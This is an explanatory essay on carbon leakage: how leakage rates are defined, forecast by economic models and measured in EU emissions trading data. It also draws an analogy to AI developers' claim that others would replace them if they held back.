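# Carbon leakage forecasts, what carbon markets showed, and what this implies for AI replacement claims

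## Carbon leakage, free allowances and the AI replacement claim

Carbon leakage is an increase in emissions outside a regulated area caused by the climate policy inside it. If a government makes it expensive to run cement kilns, builders may buy some of their cement from kilns abroad, and global emissions then fall by less than the national figures suggest. Some companies that build advanced AI systems make a similar argument, that if they held back, competitors would build much the same thing. Both arguments depend on how much of one party's activity others would take over if it stopped.

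Governments have had to answer that question for carbon since they began running carbon markets, and large sums have depended on the answer. No comparable record exists for AI, so the carbon case comes first.

### The leakage rate

The leakage rate turns the question into a percentage. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC (2007), defined it as the increase in CO2 emissions outside the countries taking action, divided by the reduction inside them. Suppose a country cuts 10 tonnes and its policy causes emissions elsewhere to rise by 2. The leakage rate is 20%, and the world is 8 tonnes better off. In general:

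net reduction = domestic cut × (1 − leakage rate)

At a leakage rate of 100%, the policy has moved emissions abroad without reducing the total. Above 100%, it has increased the total, which can happen if the foreign plants that take over production are dirtier than the domestic ones.

How much leakage matters depends on the share of the emissions cut it offsets, which public debate often overlooks. *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, a brief from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, gives the example of a policy that cuts domestic emissions by 100 tonnes. If emissions abroad rise by 95 tonnes as a result, the policy has a small environmental benefit, but few policymakers would want it. If they rise by 20 or 30 tonnes, the policy is less efficient than it looked but still achieves most of the intended reduction. Even then, a debate focused on the absolute amount of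 leakage can defeat the policy.

The definition counts only emissions "caused by the climate policy". *Carbon Leakage, Consumption, and Trade* (Grubb, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) treats leakage as the part of the emissions embodied in trade that results from differences in climate policy. A steelmaker that opens a plant in India because Indian demand is growing has caused no carbon leakage, even if it closes one in Belgium the same year. A shift in production also does not always shift emissions by the same amount, because plants can emit different amounts of carbon per tonne of steel.

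The domestic cut also has to be estimated. In a later IPCC definition, from 2014, which IPBES's *leakage effect* glossary entry reproduces, the reduction is "relative to a baseline", meaning what emissions would have been without the policy. Both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction therefore depend on a comparison between actual emissions and a scenario that nobody observed.

The European Commission uses a narrower description of carbon leakage: the transfer of emissions that occurs when strict climate policies lead companies to relocate production. This leaves out effects through world fuel markets, which the IPCC's ratio includes. Two people who quote a leakage rate may therefore mean different things.

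### Emissions trading and free allowances

Most of the evidence on leakage concerns emissions trading systems (ETSs). In the EU's system, which began in 2005, public authorities cap the total emissions of the plants it covers and issue allowances up to that cap. Each allowance permits one tonne of CO2 or the equivalent in other gases. Every year, as the European Commission explains, companies report their emissions and surrender enough allowances to match, or pay heavy fines. Companies can trade allowances, so a firm that can cut emissions cheaply can sell allowances to one that cannot, and this trading produces a carbon price. The cap falls over time. According to ICAP's *Emissions Trading Worldwide* (2026), 41 such systems are in force, covering 26% of global greenhouse gas emissions.

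A government can sell the allowances at auction or give them away, which is called free allocation. The main reason for free allocation is to keep firms from relocating. *The case for a Carbon Border Adjustment* (Cameron and Baudry, 2022) explains that, in theory, firms given free allowances still have an incentive to cut emissions, because a firm that uses up an allowance gives up the money it could have made by selling it.

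A plant that emits 100,000 tonnes a year when allowances cost €50 each pays €5 million under auctioning. If it receives 90,000 allowances free, it buys the remaining 10,000 for €500,000. Cutting one more tonne saves the plant €50 in both cases, but the annual bill differs by €4.5 million. Cameron and Baudry suggest that the total bill may affect a firm's long-term investment even where its day-to-day choices depend on the price of one more tonne, though they regard this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

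The theoretical result also assumes that the number of free allowances a firm gets does not depend on what it does next. In the EU it does, because the Commission multiplies a plant's output by a benchmark for the product, so a plant that makes less in Europe receives fewer allowances. Free allocation therefore works partly as a subsidy for continuing to produce at home, which helps prevent leakage but makes it harder to get people to use less steel and cement. Sectors that the EU judges to be at risk go on its carbon leakage list and receive a larger share of their allowances for free.

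### How emissions leak

The routes by which a policy in one place changes emissions in another are usually called channels. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), a systematic review of 64 studies, notes that the terminology varies by author. The main mechanisms are still fairly clear.

Policy debate concentrates on the competitiveness channel, in which a carbon price raises costs for regulated producers but not for their foreign rivals. Grubb and colleagues describe the regulated firm's choice as a dilemma. It can raise its prices and risk losing customers to imports, or it can absorb the cost and earn less, which gives investors a reason to put their money elsewhere. Economists call the share of the carbon cost that a firm recovers through higher prices its cost pass-through. A firm that can pass on nearly all of the cost without losing sales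 has little reason to leave.

If climate policy pushes heavy industry abroad, a company is more likely to keep its existing plant running and build its next one abroad than to move the existing plant. This is called investment leakage. Grubb and colleagues call the popular image of a factory relocating simplistic, because heavy industry has high fixed costs and equipment that cannot be moved. Investment leakage is slow and hard to detect, and a study that looks only at trade in the first few years of a policy could miss it.

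In the energy channel, a large region burns less coal, oil and gas, which lowers world prices for those fuels, and buyers elsewhere use more. This can happen even if no firm moves or loses a customer. Free allowances for steelmakers do little to prevent it because it results from lower fuel prices and has little to do with what steelmakers pay for carbon.

A carbon price can also reduce emissions abroad, because it gives firms a reason to develop cleaner processes that firms in unregulated countries can then adopt. If a domestic cut of 10 tonnes leads in this way to a cut of 1 tonne abroad, and nothing else changes emissions there, the leakage rate is negative, at −10%. Cameron and Baudry observe that policy circles give this channel little attention.

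Chen and colleagues add two more channels. Changes in prices and trade affect real incomes abroad, and therefore how much people there consume and emit. Emissions can also shift between firms within one country if a policy covers only part of a sector. A policy's overall leakage rate is the net result of all these channels, so it cannot be determined by studying only one.

### Forecasts and measurements

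Researchers estimate leakage in two ways. The first, an ex ante estimate, is a model forecast for a policy that has been proposed or adopted but has not taken effect. The modeller simulates an economy without the policy, simulates it again with the policy, and compares emissions abroad in the two runs. The comparison is exact because the modeller generates both runs, but the result depends on the modeller's assumptions, for instance about how readily buyers switch from domestic to foreign steel.

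An ex post estimate is made from observed data after a policy has taken effect. The data show only what happened with the policy, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. A common approach is to compare regulated firms with similar unregulated firms before and after the policy began. According to a report published by the UK government on leakage under the third phase of the EU ETS (2013 to 2020), the ideal comparison would be with a Europe that had no ETS. No straightforward natural experiment exists (one in which circumstances outside researchers' control divided otherwise similar firms into regulated and unregulated groups). The effect of the ETS is also hard to separate from other changes in the economy, especially when allowances are cheap. If a study detects no leakage, there may have been none, or the data may have been too noisy to show it.

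Studies of emissions trading are split about evenly between the two methods. Chen and colleagues found 41 ex ante and 38 ex post studies before excluding some for risk of bias.

### The replacement claim

The replacement claim is that if one developer did not build an AI system, others would build much the same thing. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast."

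As with leakage, the useful question is how much. The replacement rate is the share of a developer's contribution that others would supply if it abstained, and it plays the part that the leakage rate plays for carbon:

net effect of abstaining = the developer's contribution × (1 − replacement rate)

If a developer holds back and others replace 20% of its contribution, the other 80% is never made. A developer who believes the replacement rate is near 100% has little reason to hold back, because at 100% holding back changes nothing.

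The formula is the same for AI, but the rate is harder to calculate because AI progress has no common unit like tonnes of emissions. Measuring capabilities, sales or the risk a system creates would each give a different rate.

The replacement rate also depends on the period over which it is measured. Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, while training one just as good six months later is cheap. Suppose a developer abstains and a rival releases an equivalent model six months after the developer would have launched. The replacement rate is zero on the day of the cancelled launch. It is 50% over one year, because others supply the capability for 6 of the 12 months, and it rises to 75% over two years and 95% over ten. Two people can agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether the developer is replaceable, because one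 thinks six months of extra preparation would be valuable and the other thinks it would be trivial.

The leakage channels also have rough counterparts in AI. When a company abstains, customers can turn to a rival, as in the competitiveness channel. The chips and engineers it would have used become available to others, much as unburned fuel does. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related point in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, that anyone imagining the AI industry without Anthropic has to ask what all of its current staff would be doing instead.

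AI also has a counterpart to the technology channel, which lowers the replacement rate. An article in Lawfare argues that knowledge leaks from AI leaders to their competitors, so a leader that speeds up often helps the others catch up. Its example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google published in 2017 and OpenAI then used to overtake Google. If that is right, a leader that abstains also deprives its rivals of something to copy. The cheap model that arrives six months later may be cheap partly because somebody else went first, and if so, we can't assume it would arrive on schedule if nobody did.

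Leakage rates above 100% are also possible for AI, if we measure risk rather than capability. A developer who says that someone more reckless would take its place is claiming, in effect, that abstaining would increase the overall risk, just as closing a clean steel plant can raise global emissions if a dirtier one takes over its orders.

Finally, the rate depends on who abstains. Carbon cannot leak out of a policy that covers the whole world, and if all AI developers stop, no one is left to replace them. The replacement claim is therefore much easier to defend for a single company than for a country or an agreement among several countries. Replacement claims often assume that such agreements are out of reach. *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026) questions that assumption.

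### Why the speaker matters

Both rates depend on what would have happened otherwise, so nobody can observe them directly. Outsiders have to rely on models, statistical comparisons, or the word of the people involved, who often know more than anyone else but also benefit from a high estimate.

A cement company knows its profit margins, its customers' loyalty and where it plans to build next far better than a ministry does. Even cost pass-through, which should be among the easier quantities to measure, can be very hard to estimate, according to Grubb and colleagues. They add that companies will almost always fight government efforts to extract revenue from their sector, and that local politicians can rarely ignore a firm that threatens to cut jobs and relocate. The European Commission's page *The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* puts the value of free allocation to industry between 2013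 and 2025 at €255 billion. A place on the carbon leakage list was valuable, but sectors off the list also received some free allowances, so not all of that money depended on warnings about relocation.

Such warnings are hard to refute because of how they are worded. Resources for the Future notes that policymakers often speak of the *risk* of leakage, which gives them room to act and lets them argue that more protection is always desirable. If a company warned of a risk and the leakage never came, that did not prove the company wrong, particularly if it received free allowances in the meantime.

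AI developers could benefit in a different way, because a high replacement rate is a reason to let a company go on building and an argument against rules that would bind it but not its competitors. It can also settle whether building is morally justified. Carlsmith, who took a job at Anthropic in November 2025, holds that the only viable justifications for trying to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop it anyway. For anyone who shares that view, the case for building it depends almost entirely on the replacement rate. Carlsmith also acknowledges that a salary or shares in an AI company can distort a person's views.

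A claim can be true even if the people making it stand to gain from it. But steelmakers have the same reason to warn of leakage whether they are about to lose their market or are safe, so a regulator can learn little from the warning alone.

However, a manufacturer that threatens to relocate is talking about its own plans, which it can carry out, while an AI developer that says it would be replaced is talking mostly about its competitors' plans. The developer knows how difficult its own advances were and may have a good idea of how much its rivals borrow from it, but, like everyone else, it is partly guessing what those rivals would do in its absence.

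## How models forecast leakage

Economists who forecast carbon leakage have to put numbers on their guesses about what foreign competitors would do. The leakage rate they publish depends heavily on a few of those numbers, and the ones that matter most are among the hardest to estimate.

### Inside a forecast

Crisis Response Journal's *The ripple effect* reports a fairly typical result. A research team simulated the EU with a carbon price of $100 a tonne and no protection at the border. EU emissions fell by 505 million tonnes a year, but global emissions fell by only 305 million. Emissions outside the EU must therefore have risen by 200 million tonnes, a leakage rate of 40% (200/505).

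To produce figures like these, a modeller needs data on production and trade in a base year, and the emission intensity of each product, meaning the CO2 producers release per unit of output. The modeller also needs elasticities, which describe how strongly people respond to prices. If demand for a product has an elasticity of 2, a 1% price rise reduces the quantity sold by about 2%. The last input is the policy, either a carbon price or an emissions target.

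Many forecasters use a computable general equilibrium (CGE) model, which simulates a whole economy in which all prices adjust together. The modeller sets parameters so that the simulated economy reproduces the base year, then adds the policy. The computer searches for a set of prices at which supply equals demand in every market, and calculates each country's emissions from what it produces and burns at those prices. According to Chen and colleagues, users of CGE models typically set an emissions target and let the model calculate the carbon price, while users of other models mostly set the price directly.

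Matching the base year does not test a model's forecast. One modeller may assume that buyers are loyal to domestic steel and another that they will switch for a small discount, and both models can reproduce the base year exactly. Their results differ only once the modellers add the policy.

The main alternative is a partial equilibrium model, which covers one sector or a few and takes the rest of the economy as given. *Changing the Allocation Rules in the EU ETS* uses one that covers cement, steel and electricity, plus aluminium because smelters would pay more for power. Fowlie and Reguant explain in *Challenges in the Measurement of Leakage Risk* that researchers who study one industry can represent it in detail, while general equilibrium models capture trade links and energy flows across the world but are so complex that their results can be hard to interpret.

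Some models represent only the country that adopts the policy. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) points out that leakage in such a model results directly from simplifying assumptions about foreign technology and how foreign producers respond.

### A worked example

Suppose a carbon price leads a country's steel industry to cut its emissions by 20 tonnes. The industry achieves 10 tonnes of the cut by making steel more cleanly and 10 by making less of it. Foreign mills make up a share *s* of the lost output, and they emit 1.2 times as much per tonne of steel as the domestic mills did before the policy. Then:

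leakage rate = (10 × s × 1.2) / 20

| Share of lost output made abroad (s) | Extra emissions abroad | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 tonnes | 0% |
| 0.25 | 3 tonnes | 15% |
| 0.5 | 6 tonnes | 30% |
| 0.75 | 9 tonnes | 45% |
| 1 | 12 tonnes | 60% |

The domestic cut and the foreign technology are the same in every row. Changing only the assumption about who takes over the lost orders moves the leakage rate from zero to 60%. A modeller who sets *s* at 0.25 will report that the policy achieves most of its promised benefit, while one who sets it at 0.75 will report that nearly half is lost.

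Ritz (2009), in *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation*, derives a general formula of this kind. Slightly rearranged, it says that the leakage rate is the product of three factors:

- the emission intensity of foreign producers relative to domestic ones (1.2 in the example)
- the output gained abroad as a share of the output lost at home (*s*)
- the share of the domestic emissions cut that comes from lower output (10 out of 20, or 0.5)

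Cleaner production can therefore affect leakage as much as substitution does. If the steel industry had no way to make cleaner steel and achieved the whole 20-tonne cut by producing less, leakage at *s* = 0.75 would be 90% instead of 45%. If foreign mills also replaced all of the lost output, leakage would be 120%.

The relative emission intensity is uncertain too. Fowlie and Reguant note that policymakers would ideally know the emissions of the particular foreign plants that would expand, but often the best they have is a national average for the sector. They add, however, that modelled leakage is less sensitive to emission intensities than to assumptions about trade.

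### How readily buyers switch

In most general equilibrium models, the share of lost output that moves abroad depends largely on the Armington elasticity, which measures how readily buyers switch between domestic and foreign versions of a good. The economist Paul Armington proposed in 1969 that modellers treat goods from different countries as different products, so that German and Turkish steel, for example, are imperfect substitutes.

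Suppose a country buys 80 tonnes of domestic steel and 20 tonnes of imported steel, and a carbon price makes the domestic steel 5% more expensive relative to imports. With an Armington elasticity of 2, the ratio of imported to domestic steel rises by about 10%. If total purchases stay at 100 tonnes, imports grow from 20 tonnes to 21.6. With an elasticity of 8, the ratio rises by about 48% and imports grow to 27 tonnes, so the same price change moves more than four times as much production abroad.

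*Carbon policy and the structure of global trade* explains that the Armington assumption gives modellers a tractable way to avoid several problems with treating traded goods as identical. Critics object that the assumption is inconsistent with micro-level observations and has questionable implications for counterfactuals. The second criticism matters for leakage forecasts because every leakage rate is based on a comparison with a counterfactual.

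A modeller who accepts the assumption still needs a value for the elasticity. Fowlie and Reguant compare two sets of estimates for US industries. Fischer and Fox inferred theirs from differences in transport and trade costs between foreign suppliers. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan used differences between domestic and foreign energy costs, which are closer to what a carbon price would change. For flat glass, the two methods roughly agree, with trade costs giving 4.0 and energy costs 2.4 to 4.3. For ethyl alcohol, trade costs give 14.3 and energy costs 2.8 to 5.3. For cement, trade costs give −0.64 and energy costs 2.5 to 4.8. Taken literally, the negative value means that buyers import less when imports get cheaper.

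Choices within one method also matter. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan estimated nearly 200 plausible versions of their equations for each outcome. The direction of the effect was stable, but its size varied substantially between versions. This uncertainty carries through to the forecasts. Fowlie and Reguant cite a general equilibrium study in which even moderate changes to the trade elasticities significantly altered the amount of leakage and could change its sign.

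### Fuel prices and other economy-wide effects

A model that covers only trade in steel leaves out the energy channel, which works through world fuel prices. Leakage through that channel depends mainly on the supply elasticity of fossil fuels, which measures how much less coal, oil and gas producers extract when prices fall.

Boeters and Bollen (2012), in *Fossil Fuel Supply, Leakage and the Effectiveness of Border Measures*, use an extreme case to show why the supply elasticity, or how strongly extraction responds to price, matters. If producers extract the same amount whatever the price, the price falls until someone else burns all the fuel that the regulated region has given up, and leakage is 100%. Leakage is lower at more realistic elasticities, but Boeters and Bollen say that researchers struggle to determine even a single supply elasticity for each fuel.

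Boeters and Bollen also show that modelled leakage can depend on the form of the fuel supply equation. Most general equilibrium modellers represent fuel supply with a standard production function, in which the supply elasticity changes as the simulation moves away from the base year. This makes little difference for small groups of countries with moderate targets. For large groups with ambitious targets, leakage on each further tonne of cuts rises sharply. Most of that rise disappeared when Boeters and Bollen held the elasticity constant, and they regard the rise as an undesirable artefact of the model.

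To separate the energy channel from the competitiveness channel, a modeller can rerun the simulation with fuel prices fixed at their no-policy level. The remaining leakage comes from trade in goods, which is the competitiveness channel. Böhringer and Rosendahl (2026) studied both channels in *Understanding Carbon Leakage*, first with a simplified theoretical model and then with a general equilibrium model of EU climate policy. They found that the energy channel causes more leakage than the competitiveness channel unless fuel supply responds strongly to prices and fuel demand responds weakly.

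They also found that when fuel supply responds more to price, leakage through fuel markets falls but leakage through competitiveness rises. A reader who knows only that a modeller chose a high supply elasticity therefore can't tell how every part of the result will change. Böhringer and Rosendahl also found that the channels reinforce each other, so adding up separate studies of each would probably understate total leakage.

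Other economy-wide effects reduce leakage. Elliott and Fullerton (2013), in *Can a Unilateral Carbon Tax Reduce Emissions Elsewhere?*, start from general equilibrium estimates in which leakage offsets 15–25% of the emissions cut. A much simpler two-sector model had produced the opposite effect. Firms that pay for carbon replace some of their fuel with labour and capital drawn from other producers, so those producers make and emit less. Elliott and Fullerton looked for this effect in a full model with many countries and goods. Whether it outweighed ordinary leakage depended on how easily consumers could switch to untaxed goods compared with how easily firms could replace carbon with labour or capital.

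In *A Model of the Model*, Karney, Fullerton and Baylis (2025) turn this approach into a general method, using small models that can be analysed with algebra to explain the results of large ones. They identify seven economic determinants of leakage and use them to interpret results from three existing general equilibrium models. If specialists need a second model to explain the first one's results, a ministry that receives only those results is poorly placed to check them.

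Leakage forecasts can depend on base-year data as well as elasticities. In *Border Carbon Adjustments Revisited*, Böhringer, Dube and colleagues (2026) examine how the simulated effects of a carbon charge on imports depend on the design of the charge, the responsiveness of supply and demand, and the data on how countries produce, consume and trade. They treat all three as fundamental to the result.

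### What the reviews found

Forecasts vary widely because so many of their inputs are uncertain. Chen and colleagues collected leakage rates from 25 ex ante studies of emissions trading systems and found a range of −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of 27.27%. To find out why the rates varied so much, they ran a meta-regression, a statistical analysis in which each published estimate is one data point. It covered 217 estimates, many from the same studies under different assumptions.

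Estimated leakage rates were nearly 5 percentage points lower for each additional 10% of global emissions that the policy covered. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage through the competitiveness channel fell from 28% to 3% when China joined the EU's efforts.

Anti-leakage measures (carbon charges at the border or subsidies tied to output) lowered estimated leakage by about 9 percentage points. Some leakage remained in the models, partly because a border charge on steel has little effect on world fuel prices.

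The result for carbon prices is harder to interpret. In the meta-regression, higher prices went with slightly lower leakage rates, although a higher price might seem likely to drive more production abroad. Chen and colleagues describe the effect as close to zero, but it is about 0.2 percentage points per dollar, so a $50 difference in the carbon price would correspond to a difference of roughly 10 points in the leakage rate. They suggest that high prices may push firms towards cleaner production. In general equilibrium models, the carbon price also depends on many of the same assumptions as leakage, so the two can move together without one causing the other. When the reviewers looked only at other kinds of models, the effect was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

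The Armington elasticity also had no significant effect in the meta-regression, although it matters in the worked example. This null result looks more like a shortage of data than evidence that substitution is unimportant. Chen and colleagues point out that few of the estimates in their sample came with usable values for the elasticity, and that individual studies do find more leakage at higher elasticities. Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, found the same relationship in an earlier meta-regression.

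The reviews also give quite different overall figures:

| Review | What the figures cover | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 25 studies of emissions trading systems | −8.25% to 90%, mean 27.27% |
| Branger and Quirion | 25 studies from 2004 to 2012, without border charges | 2% to 41%, mean 14% |
| Grubb and colleagues | Trade-related leakage in models | 3% to 15% |

The estimates differ partly because the reviewers counted different things. The 3–15% range that Grubb and colleagues report covers leakage through trade but not through the energy channel, which is larger in many models. Chen and colleagues included studies of regional schemes within countries, where production doesn't have to move as far, and Grubb and colleagues expect leakage to be higher in smaller jurisdictions. Branger and Quirion included only studies that also simulated border charges, and 14 of their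 25 studies came from one special issue of a journal. Neither 14% nor 27% is a best estimate for any particular policy.

### Whether general equilibrium models give lower rates

Chen and colleagues found that general equilibrium models give leakage rates about 17 percentage points lower than other models. Two previous reviews, one of them by Branger and Quirion, found that general equilibrium models give higher rates. A government that picks one type of model may therefore be choosing a high or low estimate without knowing it.

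The reviewers seem to disagree mostly because they compared these models with different sets of other models. In the earlier reviews, only about a fifth of the estimates came from other models, and those estimates were unusually low. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 36% of the studies used other models, many of which covered energy or a single carbon-intensive industry, where leakage tends to be high.

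A model of one industry also divides the leaked emissions by a smaller emissions cut. Suppose heavy industry delivers a fifth of a region's emissions cut, and half of that fifth leaks through trade. A model of heavy industry alone will show 50% leakage, while a model of the whole economy will show 10%, plus whatever the energy channel adds. Both figures can be right, but quoting 50% as the leakage rate of the whole policy overstates it fivefold, before counting the energy channel.

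The two kinds of model sometimes produce different forecasts of the same quantity. Branger and Quirion compared forecasts of how much output energy-intensive industries would lose without border charges. Most general equilibrium models forecast a loss of between 0% and 3%, while models of particular sectors forecast between 8% and 15%. General equilibrium models tend to treat industries in broad groups, which can obscure the vulnerability of a particular product, and their Armington elasticities assume that many buyers will keep buying domestic goods. Models of single sectors have the opposite weakness, because researchers often choose a sector because it looks vulnerable.

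Some modellers now try to combine the approaches. *Environmental Ambition and Economic Protectionism* (2026) uses a general equilibrium model of the global steel industry that represents individual plants with different technologies.

### Forecasts above 50%

The highest forecasts mostly come from models in which a few large firms compete and foreign goods are close or perfect substitutes for domestic ones. In Ritz's model of steel, for example, each firm takes its rivals' output into account when choosing its own. When a carbon price leads the regulated firms to cut back, the market price rises and the unregulated firms expand. In the simplest version, which has a straight-line demand curve, *n* unregulated firms replace *n*/(*n* + 1) of the output that regulated firms give up, so one firm replaces half and three replace three quarters.

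Ritz applied the model to cold-rolled sheet steel in the EU. If regulated firms did not reduce their emissions per tonne of steel, leakage was around 75%. Even with reductions of up to 20%, leakage was 25–30% or much higher. Ritz adds that leakage can be much lower if the firms' products are strongly differentiated. The Armington assumption builds roughly this kind of differentiation into general equilibrium models.

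Leakage forecasts for cement can depend heavily on geography and the details of the policy. In *EU emissions trading and the cement sector*, Ponssard and Walker (2008) divided a typical western European country into a coastal region exposed to imports and an inland region initially protected from them. They assumed that cement makers would buy all their allowances at auction, at prices of up to €50 a tonne. In the model, imports into the coastal region rose sharply, and Ponssard and Walker concluded that extra imports could offset more than 70% of the sector's emissions cut. They said their simplified model did not offer definitive predictions.

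*Leakage from climate policies and border tax adjustment* reports that another cement model, which also includes transport costs, predicts leakage of only about 20%. That model assumed a lower carbon price, €15 a tonne, and applied it in most industrialised countries rather than only in the EU, which left fewer unregulated competitors. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) cites a third cement model, which predicts 29% leakage at about $50 a tonne.

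For US cement, Fowlie et al. (2012) warn that shifts in production can substantially offset the emissions cut or even reverse it. Emissions from electricity can also leak easily if power lines cross the border of the regulated area, because buyers have no reason to prefer one generator's power to another's. Chen and colleagues cite a forecast of 45% leakage from California's trading system.

General equilibrium models can also forecast very high leakage. *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage* (Babiker, 2005) simulated emissions limits under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that committed industrialised countries to cut emissions, and found leakage as high as 130%. The IPCC describes another general equilibrium study of the Kyoto Protocol, by Paltsev, who reported leakage of 10.5%, with a range of 5–15% under different assumptions about trade, capital and how sectors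 are grouped.

Both economists studied the same treaty with the same general kind of model. The IPCC attributes Babiker's higher figures mainly to the assumptions that energy-intensive products are identical wherever firms make them, that firms respond strategically to their rivals, and that production has increasing returns to scale. With increasing returns, a plant that loses customers spreads its fixed costs over less output, so its costs per tonne rise and it loses more customers. None of these assumptions is absurd for steel or cement, but together they make a small carbon cost far more damaging to regulated producers.

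Paltsev's range did not include anything close to 130% because every case in it assumed the same kind of market. This is a general problem with published ranges, which show how the result changes when the modeller adjusts some inputs, but those inputs may not include the assumption that matters most.

Most published forecasts are far below Babiker's. Branger and Quirion observed that a rate above 100% was well outside the range in their sample. They also noted that modellers compare their results with the literature and can adjust their settings, which may make forecasts converge. Twenty models that agree on roughly 14% are therefore weaker evidence than twenty independent measurements.

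The IPCC gives a better reason to doubt the highest forecasts for whole economies, which require a region to achieve most of its emissions cut by losing heavy industry. In industrialised countries, the energy-intensive industries that trade internationally produce only 15–20% of CO2 emissions. Governments have also tended to exempt or protect those industries, whereas Ponssard and Walker's 70% forecast depends on cement makers paying for every allowance.

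## What studies of actual carbon markets found

Since the EU ETS opened in 2005, economists have been able to look for leakage in data as well as in models. Most of those who studied emissions inside companies or trade in goods found little or none. The evidence of leakage is stronger for electricity traded between US states, for foreign investment and for China's regional carbon markets. A few recent studies calculate leakage rates from observed data, and their average estimates range from 13% to 25%, close to many of the forecasts.

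### How the comparison works

Economists call the usual comparison of regulated and unregulated firms, before and after a policy begins, difference-in-differences. Suppose the two groups have these emissions, in tonnes:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated firms, emissions in Europe | 100 | 85 | −15 |
| Unregulated firms, emissions in Europe | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| Regulated firms, emissions abroad | 100 | 108 | +8 |
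| Unregulated firms, emissions abroad | 100 | 106 | +6 |

The unregulated firms cut their European emissions by 5 tonnes without a carbon price, perhaps because of a recession, so the researcher credits the policy with only 10 of the 15 tonnes that the regulated firms cut. Abroad, emissions grew by 8 tonnes at the regulated firms and 6 tonnes at the others, so the researcher attributes 2 tonnes to the policy. The leakage rate is 2/10, or 20%. Using the regulated firms alone would have given 8/15, or 53%.

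The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. If researchers have data from before the policy began, they can check whether the groups moved together in those years. The method also assumes that the policy does not affect the comparison group, which is not quite true when a carbon price raises everyone's electricity bills.

The estimates can also be too imprecise to detect leakage. The 20% in the example depends on a difference of 2 tonnes between two groups that each emit about 100 tonnes abroad. If chance can easily move that difference by 3 tonnes either way, the leakage rate could be anywhere from −10% to 50%, and the researcher will report no statistically significant leakage.

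In Europe, the ETS exempts installations below certain capacity thresholds, so two companies in the same industry can differ in whether the system covers them. This gives researchers a fairly good comparison group. Trade researchers apply the same idea to flows of goods. They often use a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their size and distance apart, to test whether trade changed more where only one of the two countries had a carbon price.

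### Inside multinational companies

A company that already has plants on several continents can shift production more easily than one that would have to build a plant abroad first. In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021) therefore looked for leakage among multinationals, where they thought it most likely. They used regional emissions data that companies had reported to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that collects climate data for investors. The sample covered 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014, of which 261 owned installations regulated by the EU ETS.

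For each company, they calculated the share of its worldwide emissions that came from Europe. If the ETS was pushing production out, that share should have fallen faster at regulated companies than at the others, but it did not. Across a dozen combinations of samples, the difference between the two groups was never more than 0.7 percentage points a year and never statistically significant. In most of them, the European share held up slightly better at regulated companies. The same was true of manufacturers in sectors on the carbon leakage list.

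Regulated companies cut their European emissions by about 9% relative to unregulated companies, which is close to what researchers using government data have found. The absence of leakage therefore did not simply result from the ETS having no effect.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also estimated how much leakage they could have missed. In the full sample, the largest effect they could not statistically rule out was an extra fall of 1.27 percentage points a year in the European share. They converted this into tonnes, assuming that each company's worldwide emissions stayed the same, and divided the result by the cut that regulated companies made in Europe between 2008 and 2014. This gave an upper limit on leakage of about 14%. For companies that already had European emissions when they first reported, the limit was between 6% and 9%.

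The 14% figure is uncertain as a leakage rate because its denominator is the whole cut that these companies made in Europe, whatever the cause. A leakage rate is the leaked emissions divided by only the cut that the policy caused. If the ETS caused half of the total cut, the same leaked tonnes would give a leakage rate of 28%.

The estimates in tonnes are much less precise than those based on shares. In the full sample, the average annual change in European emissions was 0.515 million tonnes lower for regulated companies than for the others, and the change in emissions elsewhere was 0.107 million tonnes higher. Taken at face value, that is a leakage rate of 21%. But the margin of error on the non-European figure is so wide that it includes both a substantial fall and a rise nearly as large as the European cut. Using shares removes much of this noise, because anything that changes a company's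 emissions by the same proportion everywhere leaves the shares unchanged. The study is good evidence against very high leakage inside multinationals, but not against a rate of 10% or 20%.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested several other weaknesses in their data. Companies choose whether to report, and those that do are larger than average, but their emissions had not been growing any faster or slower. The reported European figures correlate well (0.88) with the verified emissions in the EU's register. The sample starts two years after the ETS did, so it has no data from before the scheme. They argue that allowances were so cheap in the trial phase, from 2005 to 2007, that firms had little reason to respond until 2008.

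They also checked whether companies moved more emissions when carbon was expensive. The price ranged from €24 a tonne in 2008 to €4 in 2013, and overall they found no significant relationship. In one test, the European share of emissions fell as the price rose, but only at companies whose other operations were in places with fairly strict climate policy. The effect was weaker at companies with operations in laxer places, which is the reverse of what leakage theory predicts.

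This kind of study can only detect emissions that move within a company. If a European steelmaker loses a customer to an unrelated mill in Turkey, the mill's extra emissions don't appear in the steelmaker's report. Researchers have to look at trade to find that kind of leakage.

### Imports and exports

In *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, Naegele and Zaklan (2019) studied the carbon embodied in traded goods, meaning the CO2 emitted in making them. They combined trade data with administrative records from the ETS to see whether emission costs had changed what Europe bought and sold. They found no evidence of leakage with any of four measures of policy strictness, either in net trade or in trade between pairs of countries.

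The study's trade data covered only 2004, 2007 and 2011. The ETS did not exist in 2004 and was still in its trial phase in 2007, so most of the study's evidence about a working carbon price comes from 2011.

Branger, Quirion and Chevallier studied cement and steel, two of the industries for which modellers had forecast the most leakage, in *Carbon Leakage and Competitiveness of Cement and Steel Industries* (2016). They derived an equation relating net imports to demand at home, demand abroad and the carbon price, and estimated it for the first two phases of the ETS, from 2005 to 2012. They found that demand affected net imports, but found no evidence that the carbon price did.

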